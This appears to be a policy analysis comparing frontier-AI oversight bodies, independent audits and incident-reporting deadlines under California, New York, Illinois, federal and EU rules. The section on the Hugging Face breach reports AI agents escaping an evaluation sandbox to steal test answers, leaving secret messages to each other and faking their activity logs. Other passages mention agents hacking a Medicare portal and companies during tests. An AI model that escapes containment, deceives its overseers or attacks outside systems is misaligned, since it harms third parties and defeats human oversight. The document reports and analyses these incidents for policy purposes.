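The other main argument is that courts act too late. A judge can stop a dangerous release only if somebody brings a case, and the attorney general can't bring one without knowing about the danger. The Division would have helped by advising the attorney general on possible violations. But an agency that only receives reports would not be much faster than a court, because it would still have to persuade somebody else to act.

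The export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 also complicate this argument, because the federal government acted quickly without a specialist regulator. But it improvised with powers meant for other purposes, so an agency's main advantage may be better-informed decisions rather than faster ones.

### Where SB 53 sends reports

SB 53 divided the work among three existing bodies instead of creating a new regulator. Developers send incident reports to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's disaster response. Large developers also send it summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The attorney general enforces the law in court, and the Department of Technology recommends changes to the law's thresholds.

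The Office of Emergency Services is a sensible agency to receive emergency reports, and it has some relevant experience from running the state's cybersecurity center. But SB 53 does not require it to judge whether developers' risk assessments are sound, and it has almost no power to write rules beyond deciding which federal reporting standards developers may follow instead of the state's.

Choosing an existing agency is consistent with what Anthropic wanted in 2024, but it is weak evidence of the company's influence. A law that lets developers decide what goes in their safety frameworks gives a regulator much less to do, so there is less reason to create a new agency.

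### New York's office

In New York, by contrast, Hochul's chapter amendments added a new office even as they weakened most of the RAISE Act. The version the legislature first passed relied on the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services, much as California's law relies on its emergency office. The amendments moved oversight to the new office, which is in the Department of Financial Services. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists this among the few important differences from SB 53.

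Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the office will receive safety incident reports from developers and the public, and large developers' summaries of their internal risk assessments. It must review the developers' incident reports and may pass them to other agencies, including the attorney general, who can sue for the main fines. After notice and a hearing, the office can itself impose the smaller daily fine for failing to file an ownership statement.

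It can also adopt any rules needed to carry out the act and consider new reporting or publication requirements. For example, it could require developers to send it their safety frameworks or publish more information after an incident. The act does not expressly let it decide what precautions a framework must contain.

The act bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York unless it has filed an ownership statement and paid its share of the office's costs. This requirement is closer to registration than to licensing, because the act gives the office no power to reject a developer on the ground that its model is unsafe.

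The act sets no budget or staffing level. Large developers will pay all the direct and indirect costs of administering it, in proportional shares. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that this charge was in neither the earlier versions of the bill nor California's law. If the office cost $10 million a year, as the federal center does, and eight companies split the cost equally, each would pay $1.25 million, or 0.25% of the $500 million in revenue that a company must exceed to count as large. Startups below that threshold would pay nothing.

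### Why New York got an office and California did not

The office was one of the concessions the RAISE Act's sponsors won in return for giving up most of their bill. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but New York lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that Hochul opened negotiations with a text almost identical to SB 53. After a stalemate, legislators won back several stronger provisions. Senator Gounardes counted the office, which has broader authority than California's, among the gains. In California, by contrast, Wiener gave up the Division to save the rest of SB 1047.

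The New York office also had less to regulate, because the release ban and the mandatory audit had been dropped by December 2025. It would supervise disclosure rather than judge whether developers had made their models safe enough. Anthropic had objected to the Frontier Model Division mainly because the state might enforce mistaken safety standards. That objection applies much less to an office that decides what developers must report.

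The choice of department probably helped too. The Department of Financial Services already supervises banks and insurers and bills them for the cost. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department as a leader in cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade. The department could therefore offer experience with incident reports and a way to fund the office, though not experience with frontier models.

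Another reason may have been Hochul's complaint, in the memorandum that accompanied her signature, that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity." One remedy is to have an office write the details. Anthropic made the opposite argument in California, where it worried that an agency would make the law less predictable.

Companies had some reason to be wary of New York's Department of Financial Services. When it began licensing cryptocurrency businesses in 2015, several left the state rather than apply. But OpenAI and Anthropic reacted favorably to the RAISE Act, which suggests that companies could accept a new office if the law it administered was mild. The act does not take effect until January 2027, so it is not yet known how strict the office will be.

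### The EU's AI Office

The European Commission set up its AI Office in early 2024, before the AI Act became law. The office is part of the Commission, not an independent agency, and the EU budget pays for it. By 2025 it had more than 125 staff, including lawyers, economists and technical specialists, although many worked on research funding and industrial policy rather than supervising models.

The office organized the drafting of the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, helps the Commission prepare guidelines, receives developers' documents and incident reports, and investigates possible violations. It can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Developers do not need its approval before releasing a model.

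The EU's AI Office is much more powerful than New York's office, which can demand information but has no express power to test models or order changes to them. But the AI Office is no better protected from politics, because its staff answer to the European Commission, which also wants to attract AI investment to Europe and negotiates trade with the United States.

### From licensing to testing in Congress

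Licensing had its best prospects in 2023, when the leading developer asked for it. In May of that year, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability. The agency would be able to revoke a company's license if it did not meet safety standards. At the same hearing, an IBM representative argued for regulating particular uses of AI instead.

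The subcommittee's leaders, Josh Hawley and the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal, turned the idea into a short framework that September. An independent oversight body would license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4, and of models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. Developers would have to test their models before release, manage risks and report harmful incidents. The body could audit developers, and its staff would have to follow conflict-of-interest rules.

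The case for licensing is that it stops a dangerous model before anyone can use it or copy its weights. But the regulator has to judge every release, including the many harmless ones, with tests that may miss the danger. Delays also hurt a new company with one product more than a large company with several. Critics therefore suspected OpenAI of wanting to keep out competitors, although Altman had proposed exempting smaller developers.

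OpenAI later changed its position. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI. ABC News reports that by August 2026 the company was asking policymakers to give more money and support to the federal center, which has no licensing power.

Hawley and Blumenthal followed with a narrower proposal in September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would create a testing program in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Developers would have to take part and hand over information on request, including model weights. A company that released a model without complying would owe at least $1 million a day. The department would have to recommend to Congress a permanent system of federal oversight.

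The bill, which has not passed, would require developers to take part in the tests but would not require their models to pass, so it is not quite licensing. A company could comply, receive an alarming result and still release the model, unless Congress had by then given some official the power to stop it. The program would mainly give the government better evidence.

### Putting the federal center into law

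A less ambitious plan would give the existing federal center a legal basis. The Biden administration founded the center in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 and has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the House Science Committee approved a bill by Jay Obernolte in June 2026 to put the center into law. The bill would require the Commerce Department to establish it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology within 60 days (House Science Committee, 2026). That month Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a broader draft that also covered the center. A summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes its guidelines and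 standards as voluntary. In the Senate, Todd Young and Maria Cantwell reintroduced a bill with a similar provision, according to *Tech bills of the week* (2026).

These bills have attracted support from both parties, probably because they would not let the center compel developers to do anything. A law would make it harder for a future administration to close the center, but it would not guarantee the center's budget, which Congress has to appropriate separately. It also might not make the center independent, since the commerce secretary would appoint the director under the Obernolte-Trahan draft.

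### The Under Secretary for AI Security

The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, would create a much stronger regulator. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would receive incident reports, keep a register of large developers, and license the outside organizations that assess the largest companies' safety work. The under secretary would also set minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days, according to Rep. Trahan's office.

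That last power goes further than any of the American state laws, which let developers choose their own precautions. It also goes further than the Frontier Model Division's power after June 2024, when developers only had to consider the state's guidance. The under secretary could not license models, and the commerce secretary would issue any emergency order to stop one.

The bill's thresholds are close to what Anthropic requested in 2024. The under secretary could raise them by regulation, which would exempt more developers, but the summary mentions no power to lower them.

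*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticizes the bill for establishing the under secretary's position in a single line of its definitions section while giving it a long list of duties. This is a serious practical weakness because the under secretary would have six months to recruit specialists, consult the public, and finish rules on frameworks, outside assessors and model modifications. The federal center has had difficulty keeping a director, which suggests that this would be hard. The commerce secretary would also choose the under secretary, so the new regulator could be as exposed to political pressure as the center is.

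The Trump administration may have introduced a form of licensing without a new law or agency. It set up voluntary reviews of new frontier models in June (Roll Call, 2026) and later adopted a framework that it had not published by mid-October. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Under a licensing law, developers could at least read the rules and challenge a refusal in court.

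## Independent audits

A government with few specialists of its own can make developers pay outsiders to check their work. People use the word "audit" for several different jobs:

- Checking a company against its own safety framework. If the framework promises a biological weapons test before every release, the auditor looks for the test records and checks their dates.
- Checking a company against the law. The auditor asks whether the company met its legal duties, such as reporting incidents on time.
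- Testing the model itself. Evaluators try to get dangerous help from the model and measure how much they get.

A company can follow a weak safety framework perfectly and still release a dangerous model. The value of a compliance audit therefore depends on what the law requires. SB 1047 required reasonable care, so its auditors would have had to judge whether a developer's precautions were good enough. Auditors under the Illinois law, which lets developers choose their precautions, will mostly check whether developers did what they said they would.

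| Measure | What the outside body checks | How often | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 as passed | Compliance with the bill | Yearly from 2026 | Vetoed |
| RAISE Act, early draft | Compliance with the bill | Yearly | Dropped |
| SB 53, July 2025 | Compliance with the developer's own framework, and whether the framework is clear enough to check | Yearly from 2030 | Dropped |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act as now in law | Nothing; developers disclose how they use outside assessors | No audit | Enacted |
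| Illinois SB 315 | Compliance with the law, including the developer's own framework | Yearly from 2028 | Enacted |
| Michigan HB 4668 | Compliance with the developer's own framework | Yearly | Pending |
| EU Code of Practice | The model | For the most powerful models, with exceptions | Voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act | Compliance with the developer's own framework; for the largest developers, also whether it is adequate | Yearly; at least every six months for adequacy | Pending |

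### The case for outside checks

SB 53 lets California fine a developer that breaks its own safety framework, but the state first has to learn of the violation. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* pointed out that, without audits, this would depend almost entirely on an insider speaking up. If a developer sees a one-in-ten chance of getting caught skipping a test, its expected fine is at most $100,000. An auditor who asks for the test records every year raises that chance considerably.

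Newsom's expert group also favored outside checks, because thousands of outsiders can look for risks, they have more varied backgrounds than a developer's staff, and they have no commercial ties to the developer. In July 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted these reasons to justify a yearly audit of compliance with safety frameworks. But the first two reasons support letting many people test the models. One firm reading a company's records offers only the third, independence, and even that is doubtful if the company pays the firm.

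### How the audits disappeared in California and New York

Under SB 1047, auditors with access to unredacted documents would have listed any violations and assessed the developer's internal controls. The developer would have published a redacted report, and the attorney general could have asked for the full one. The June 2024 draft had also required an auditor's certificate before release.

There is little evidence that opponents defeated SB 1047's audit requirement in particular. Anthropic did not ask Wiener to remove it in any of its fifteen requests, and Newsom did not mention it in his veto message. The experts he then appointed recommended outside assessment.

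Sources disagree about when New York's RAISE Act lost its audit requirement. The version that both houses approved in June 2025 contains no such requirement, so the sponsors had apparently given it up before Hochul began negotiating. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says instead that the legislature passed an audit requirement and that it disappeared during months of negotiations with heavy industry influence. The California committee also described the act, after its passage, as requiring audits, but the committee's footnote leads to an earlier print of the bill. New York's legislature does not publish committee analyses like California's, so it is hard to establish who asked for the change. Industry groups opposed the bill, so their influence is plausible but unproven.

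SB 53 is much better documented. On July 16, 2025, the Assembly committee announced that Wiener had agreed to add yearly audits. Auditors would have checked whether a developer had followed its framework and whether the framework was clear enough to tell. The developer would have kept the full report and sent the attorney general a summary within 30 days. Auditors who broke the rules would have faced fines. The committee delayed the requirement until 2030 because critics had said there were too few qualified auditors.

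About six weeks later the audit was gone. In September the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection put it first on its list of changes made to satisfy opponents, without naming the opponents who had asked for it. Their letters don't settle the matter:

- The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association wrote a joint letter that the committee printed in September. It complained about trade secrets, fines and reporting deadlines, but by then there was no audit left to oppose. The earlier letter it mentions dates from July 12, before the committee added the audit.
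- OpenAI wrote to Newsom on August 11. It asked California to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. That would have excused OpenAI from the audit along with the rest of the bill, but it was not a request to delete the audit.

Transformer reported that companies were making most of their complaints privately in Wiener's office, objecting to needless paperwork and the exposure of trade secrets. Both complaints apply to an audit. Wiener had accepted the audit in July, and the experts whose report he was implementing supported audits, so he would probably have kept it if nobody had objected. This is strong evidence that opposition removed the audit, although no one has identified who was responsible.

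### What Illinois requires

Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 "overwhelmingly" in May 2026, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The bill requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

Levi and colleagues say that the auditor checks compliance with the whole act and assesses the developer's internal controls, while the NYU center says that the auditor checks whether the developer follows its own framework. These descriptions overlap because the act requires developers to follow their frameworks. In both, the auditor does not test the model or decide whether the framework is good enough.

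The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have technical expertise in frontier model safety. Davis Wright Tremaine adds that the law requires screening for conflicts of interest. The report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain each deviation and recommend improvements. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a redacted copy with a summary and send it to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The developer must keep the report for as long as the model exists and five years afterward.

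*Illinois AI oversight law enacted, but questions loom over implementation* (Miller, 2026) reported that technology lobbyists planned to seek adjustments before the law takes effect, so the details could still change.

### Why the audit survived in Illinois

The trade associations NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress opposed SB 315. They called its audit requirement premature because there were no certified auditors, agreed methods or accepted safety standards. But Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill. A trade association has difficulty persuading legislators that an audit is unworkable when the companies that will be audited accept it.

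Of the possible explanations for the different outcome, the delayed start is the easiest to reject. SB 53 would have given developers and auditors more than four years to prepare, compared with 18 months in Illinois, and opponents still got the audit removed.

The narrower task is a better explanation for the difference between Illinois and SB 1047, since auditors in Illinois won't have to decide what reasonable care means. But the audit in SB 53 was at least as narrow, so the scope of the task can't explain why California dropped its audit and Illinois did not.

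The best-documented explanation is that companies wanted a national template. OpenAI endorsed the rules that the three states share as the basis for a national standard, and MultiState describes its support in Illinois as a "sudden change of heart." In *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, Dunne (2026) argues that the three laws look like a coordinated set, to which Illinois added the audit. But a company that wanted only uniform rules should have asked Illinois to leave the audit out, because neither California nor New York had one. OpenAI may have considered the audit a small concession for a standard that Congress might copy. It later went further when a top executive endorsed outside reviews in a federal bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

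Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in April, only weeks before the vote, and the resulting alarm may have made legislators more willing to act. The evidence for this explanation is mostly the timing. The alarm also doesn't explain the audit well, because a legislator worried about a model's hacking ability would more naturally ask for tests of the model than for a check of the company's records.

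Election-year politics is the weakest explanation. Pritzker was seeking reelection and used the signing to criticize Washington's inaction, so he evidently saw some advantage in the bill. But the legislature voted before both Bores's primary and the November elections, so legislators could not have known that opposing the AI super PACs would be fairly safe.

The companies' support probably mattered most, and the wish for a national standard best explains OpenAI's support. The outcome in Illinois was therefore a defeat more for the trade associations than for the largest developers.

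### Is there anyone to do the audits?

Opponents are right that frontier AI has no equivalent of the accounting profession. Commenters on a draft of the California experts' report cited the lack of evaluation standards, the immature science of measurement, and outsiders' difficulty getting access to models.

These objections are serious if auditors must certify that a model is safe, but weaker if they only check compliance. An auditor can find out whether a company ran a promised test, or whether the right executive approved a release, without a settled science of biological risk. The Assembly committee also argued that governments can create a market for a useful service by requiring it, and that waiting for the market to mature first could mean waiting for a disaster.

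A bigger difficulty is that some frameworks commit developers to very little. The NYU center cites a company that says it "may also solicit external expert input." An auditor could never find the company in breach of that statement. Audits may even give developers another reason to keep their commitments vague. SB 53's abandoned clause would have sensibly addressed this by requiring auditors to report whether the framework was clear enough to check.

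Auditors also depend on the records a company kept as it made its decisions. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, criticizes the FRONTIER Act for lacking such records and argues that its oversight would begin too late. If engineers decide in a meeting to skip a test and nobody records the decision, an auditor who arrives ten months later may find only an explanation tidied up after the fact.

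### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

A developer that chooses and pays its auditor can replace one it considers too strict. The small number of large frontier developers makes this worse, because an auditor with five clients loses a fifth of its clients if one leaves.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, a 2013 paper by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, shows how much auditors' independence matters. It reports an experiment with polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which normally hired and paid their own auditors. Those auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For about half the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied,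 and the factories reduced their pollution.

Auditing an AI company is much harder than measuring smoke, but the auditors' incentives are similar. The Illinois law screens for conflicts of interest. The FRONTIER Act bars auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other and forbids payment that depends on the result. These rules stop crude bribery, but an auditor could still go easy on a client to get hired again, which random assignment would prevent.

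### Leaked secrets

Auditors need to see documents that would interest competitors, criminals and foreign governments, and every additional person with access increases the risk of a leak. But auditors can usually check compliance using test reports, emails and interviews, without a copy of the model's weights.

The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act lets a developer require compliance auditors to work on its premises. The developer can also restrict their notes and stop them from removing documents. These restrictions address the fear of leaks well, but a company could also use them to slow an auditor down. For its more demanding safety assessments, the bill therefore requires that restrictions be narrowly tailored and that the assessor disclose any material limit on its access.

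Redactions protect secrets in the published reports but leave readers with less information. The FRONTIER Act would let federal officials, and state attorneys general who opt in, challenge redactions they consider overbroad in a safety assessment. The under secretary would then have 30 days to decide whether the redaction was justified.

### Outside evaluation in Europe

The EU's Code of Practice concentrates on the model instead of the company's records. Developers that sign it agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most powerful models, in addition to their own tests. There are two exceptions:

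- The developer can show that the model is at least about as safe as one that has already gone through the full risk assessment.
- The developer looked for qualified evaluators early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and could not find any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The exception for developers that search for an outside evaluator and find none answers the complaint that the auditing field is immature, while keeping outside testing. The exception becomes harder to claim as more evaluators enter the field. But a developer that offers poor terms may find no evaluator, and the developer itself makes the final judgment about risk.

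Dunne argues that the US federal proposal is more demanding than European law because it requires an outside assessment where the EU accepts a manufacturer's own declaration. The comparison works best for what the AI Act calls high-risk systems. Frontier models have separate rules in Europe. The Code's outside tests can reveal dangers that a compliance audit in Illinois would miss, but the Code is voluntary.

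### Licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, Obernolte and Trahan's June 2026 draft already included "independent verification organizations." The FRONTIER Act has two levels of outside review.

The bill would require companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development and earned more than $50 million in revenue over the previous three years to have a yearly audit of compliance with their own frameworks, closely resembling the Illinois audit. Those that have spent at least $10 billion and earned more than $5 billion would also have to hire a federally licensed verifier to judge whether their precautions are adequate. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and cosponsor, said in a statement published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office that tying the bill's coverage to development spending would spare smaller companies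 unnecessary red tape.

The verifier would report at least every six months, to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften the findings first. The developer would have 14 days to describe its response, and the verifier would then have seven days to say whether it considered that response adequate. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

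The bill defines adequate precautions as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. If a model has benefits B, and a catastrophe with probability p would cause harm H, the simplest reading is that the model passes when

B > p × H

Suppose a model is worth $50 billion to society and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The model would pass if the chance of catastrophe were below 5%. Many people would consider even a 4% chance outrageous, and a more useful model could pass with a higher one. The verifier would also have to estimate that chance, which nobody knows how to do reliably and which is much harder than anything an Illinois auditor has to determine.

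King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that licensing organizations to judge frameworks is better than writing detailed technical standards into law, because methods will change. The bill also deals sensibly with the shortage of verifiers. The largest developers would have at least a year to hire one after the government first licensed a verifier with room for new clients.

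The government could order a new assessment at any time to check a verifier's findings, which is the closest any of these measures comes to the rechecks in Gujarat. It could also revoke the license of a verifier that missed serious problems. But the bill would protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless their willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. This protection might persuade cautious firms to become verifiers, but it would also remove one reason for them to be careful.

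The bill would fine developers up to $1 million a day for failing to hire a verifier, denying it access or misrepresenting its findings. It sets no fine for rejecting the verifier's advice, though it directs the under secretary to write rules on when developers must take corrective action. Unless those rules are strict, a developer could receive a bad assessment, honestly describe its inadequate response and keep the model on the market, as long as the danger was not imminent.

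In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which works on auditing, called the bill the strongest federal proposal to date but asked for clearer auditing provisions. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party and shows the bill pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

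## Incident reporting deadlines and scope

An annual auditor may not learn of a stolen model until months after the theft. The state laws and the EU's rules therefore also require developers to report safety incidents soon after they happen. A reporting duty has four parts: which events count as incidents, what starts the reporting period, how long it lasts, and who receives the report. Companies argued openly about the deadline, but the definition of an incident has mattered much more.

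### What counts as an incident

SB 1047 defined an incident by the danger it revealed. In the June 2024 version, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarized, an incident was an event that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" in one of four ways:

- a model acting on its own "other than at the request of a user"
- the theft, accidental release or escape of a model's weights, or unauthorized access to them
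- the "critical failure of technical or administrative controls"
- someone's unauthorized use of a model to cause or enable catastrophic harm

Nobody had to be hurt. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 used nearly the same list.

SB 53 has a different list. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), a "critical safety incident" is one of the following:

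- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, if someone dies or is physically injured as a result
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- a developer's loss of control over a frontier model, if this kills or physically injures someone
- a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behavior, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk"

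Only the deception category can apply before anyone suffers harm. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that the amended RAISE Act and the Illinois law use the same definition.

The committee's list of changes made to satisfy opponents of SB 53 says that some categories of incident were limited to those that "actually result in harm." This is good evidence that opposition narrowed the definition of an incident, though the committee did not name the opponents responsible. Anthropic was probably not one of them, at least judging by its July 2024 letter to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which asked for a later deadline but not a narrower definition.

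The EU's definition falls between the two. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay, and the Code of Practice sets the deadlines. According to CSIS, developers have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach (even if it injures nobody), ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

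| Measure | What starts the clock | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 as passed | Learning of the incident, or of facts that support a reasonable belief in one | 72 hours | Attorney general |
| SB 53 | Discovering the incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| RAISE Act as amended | Reasonable belief that an incident occurred | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
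| Illinois SB 315 | Facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| EU Code of Practice | Learning that the model was involved | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | AI Office |

In all three states, developers must report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. In California and Illinois, that report goes to the police or another suitable authority. For other incidents, CSIS lists a 15-day deadline in both California and Illinois, but Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* lists 72 hours for the Illinois law as signed. Michigan's pending bill would let developers decide whether and how to report.

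When a reporting deadline starts can matter as much as how many days it allows. Suppose a developer sees signs on Monday that someone has copied its weights, and confirms it on Friday. In New York and Illinois, the deadline probably runs from Monday, because the signs are enough for a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. In California, the developer could argue that it discovered the incident only on Friday. Hochul's office described New York's deadline as running from when a developer determines that an incident occurred, but the Future of Privacy Forum confirms that a reasonable belief is enough.

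### Weights stolen on a Monday

Suppose a developer learns at 9 a.m. on a Monday that thieves have copied the weights of its best model. The table shows when its report is due if the theft has hurt nobody, and when it is due if the developer learns at the same time that the thieves have already used the model in an attack that seriously injured someone.

| Measure | Nobody hurt | Someone seriously injured |
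|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 as passed | Thursday, 9 a.m. | Thursday, 9 a.m. |
| RAISE Act as passed | Thursday, 9 a.m. | Thursday, 9 a.m. |
| SB 53 | No report | Tuesday, 15 days later |
| RAISE Act as amended | No report | Thursday, 9 a.m. |
| Illinois SB 315 | No report | Thursday, 9 a.m. |
| EU Code of Practice | Saturday | Saturday for the theft; 15 days for the injury |

The Thursday deadlines under SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would apply only if the theft demonstrably raised the risk of catastrophic harm. That would be easy to show for a model that could help build a biological weapon, but the developer of a weaker model could have disputed it.

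The fastest and slowest laws set reporting deadlines 12 days apart for incidents in which someone is hurt. The difference is greater if nobody is hurt, because one law still requires a report within days and another requires none. For example, SB 53 would not require a company in San Francisco to tell the state that a foreign intelligence service had stolen its frontier model. The theft would arguably become reportable if the thieves injured a guard on the way out, although the injury would not make the stolen model any more dangerous.

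The 24-hour rule has the same gap. It applies only when a *critical safety incident* poses an imminent risk. If the thieves announce that they will attack a hospital the next day, the rule probably still doesn't apply, because the theft has not yet resulted in an injury. Any sensible company would call the police anyway, but a reporting law is meant to avoid relying on companies' good sense.

The case for the narrower definition is that a broad one produces many reports of little value, and that a file describing the weaknesses of every leading developer would itself be worth stealing. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. These are good reasons to leave out minor intrusions, but not the theft of a frontier model, which should be rare and which a government could respond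 to in the first few days, for example by warning likely targets.

### The Hugging Face breach

The definition was first seriously tested in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to an evaluation. OpenAI was using the evaluation to measure how well the models could hack, and had switched off the safety filters that normally block hacking. The agents reached the internet through an unknown flaw in the one service that connected their test environment to the outside. About 700 agents took part, according to Mission Local.

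On August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The breach had injured nobody, so only the deception category could have applied. The law's exclusion for evaluations covers only tests designed to elicit the deceptive behavior, whereas OpenAI was testing hacking skill and did not intend an attack on a real company. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstated this exclusion when it partly explained the result by saying that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

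Arnold and Llerena reviewed the category's conditions in July and found each uncertain. They did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an independent investigation, which found that agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs. That makes deception much easier to establish than it was when Snow testified.

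The requirement that the deception demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk" is harder to meet. The breach caused little financial damage, and a lawyer for the company could argue that it fell far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Arnold and Llerena's best criticism is that nobody can judge whether an incident meets this requirement without the facts that a report is supposed to supply. A developer that investigates less can more easily conclude that it has nothing to report.

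Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the breach, and he is probably right. The models acted in ways no user had requested, and the controls meant to contain them failed. The state would still have had to show an increased risk of catastrophic harm and that the models were large and expensive enough for the bill to cover, but it would not also have had to prove deception.

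A shorter deadline would have made no difference. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the agents compromised Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19, connected it to Hugging Face on July 20, and told the public on July 21. If a 72-hour deadline had started at the breach, it would have expired by July 16, before OpenAI knew anything was wrong. OpenAI went public one day after connecting the activity to Hugging Face, well within the shortest general deadline in any of the state laws.

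### Is 72 hours too short?

In July 2024, Anthropic asked for SB 1047's incident reporting deadline to be extended from 72 hours to 15 days. Drawing on its experience deploying models, it argued that the shorter deadline would probably distract the people responding to an incident more than it would help. After a theft, for example, the engineers who understand what happened also have to stop it, and they may not know within three days what the thieves took. A hurried report may be wrong, and the company's lawyers will want to check it carefully.

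Companies in other industries already work to such deadlines. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives a company 72 hours to notify the regulator after it becomes aware of a personal data breach. Congress also chose 72 hours in its 2022 law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, counted from when a company reasonably believes an attack has occurred. American bank regulators allow 36 hours. Security teams at banks and power companies are as busy during an attack as those at an AI company.

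These rules are workable because the first report can be short. Under the data protection rule, a company may send what it knows and add the rest in stages. SB 53 requires even less: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer can amend the report later. One employee could write that in an hour, so Anthropic's objection is weak here. It would be much stronger if a full account of the causes were due by the deadline.

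Companies left to choose their own timing have sometimes taken far longer than 15 days. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologized and said it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that Gemini had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and disclosed it only when a newspaper asked.

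Not every incident is urgent, so Arnold and Llerena would keep rapid deadlines for the few most severe cases and allow more time for others, such as the Hugging Face breach. Where a quick report would interfere with the response to an incident, they suggest a simple notice first and a thorough report afterward. This meets Anthropic's concern without leaving the government uninformed for two weeks.

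Anthropic's influence on California's deadline is plausible but hard to prove. Wiener kept the 72-hour deadline in August 2024 despite the company's request to extend it. The California State Assembly analysis of July 2025 shows that SB 53 already had the 15-day limit before the concessions that narrowed the definition. That limit matches Anthropic's proposal, but the EU's AI Act also uses 15 days as its general limit for incidents involving high-risk systems, so Wiener could have taken the figure from there.

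### Why New York kept 72 hours

Hochul's chapter amendments brought most of the RAISE Act into line with SB 53, but the incident reporting deadline stayed at 72 hours. The negotiations were private, and there is no public record of why. The most likely reason is that the sponsors, who won back several stronger provisions, wanted to keep a deadline they had already passed.

The 72-hour deadline was also an easy choice because the new recipient of the reports, the Department of Financial Services, already had procedures built around that limit. The department has required banks and insurers to report cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours since 2017.

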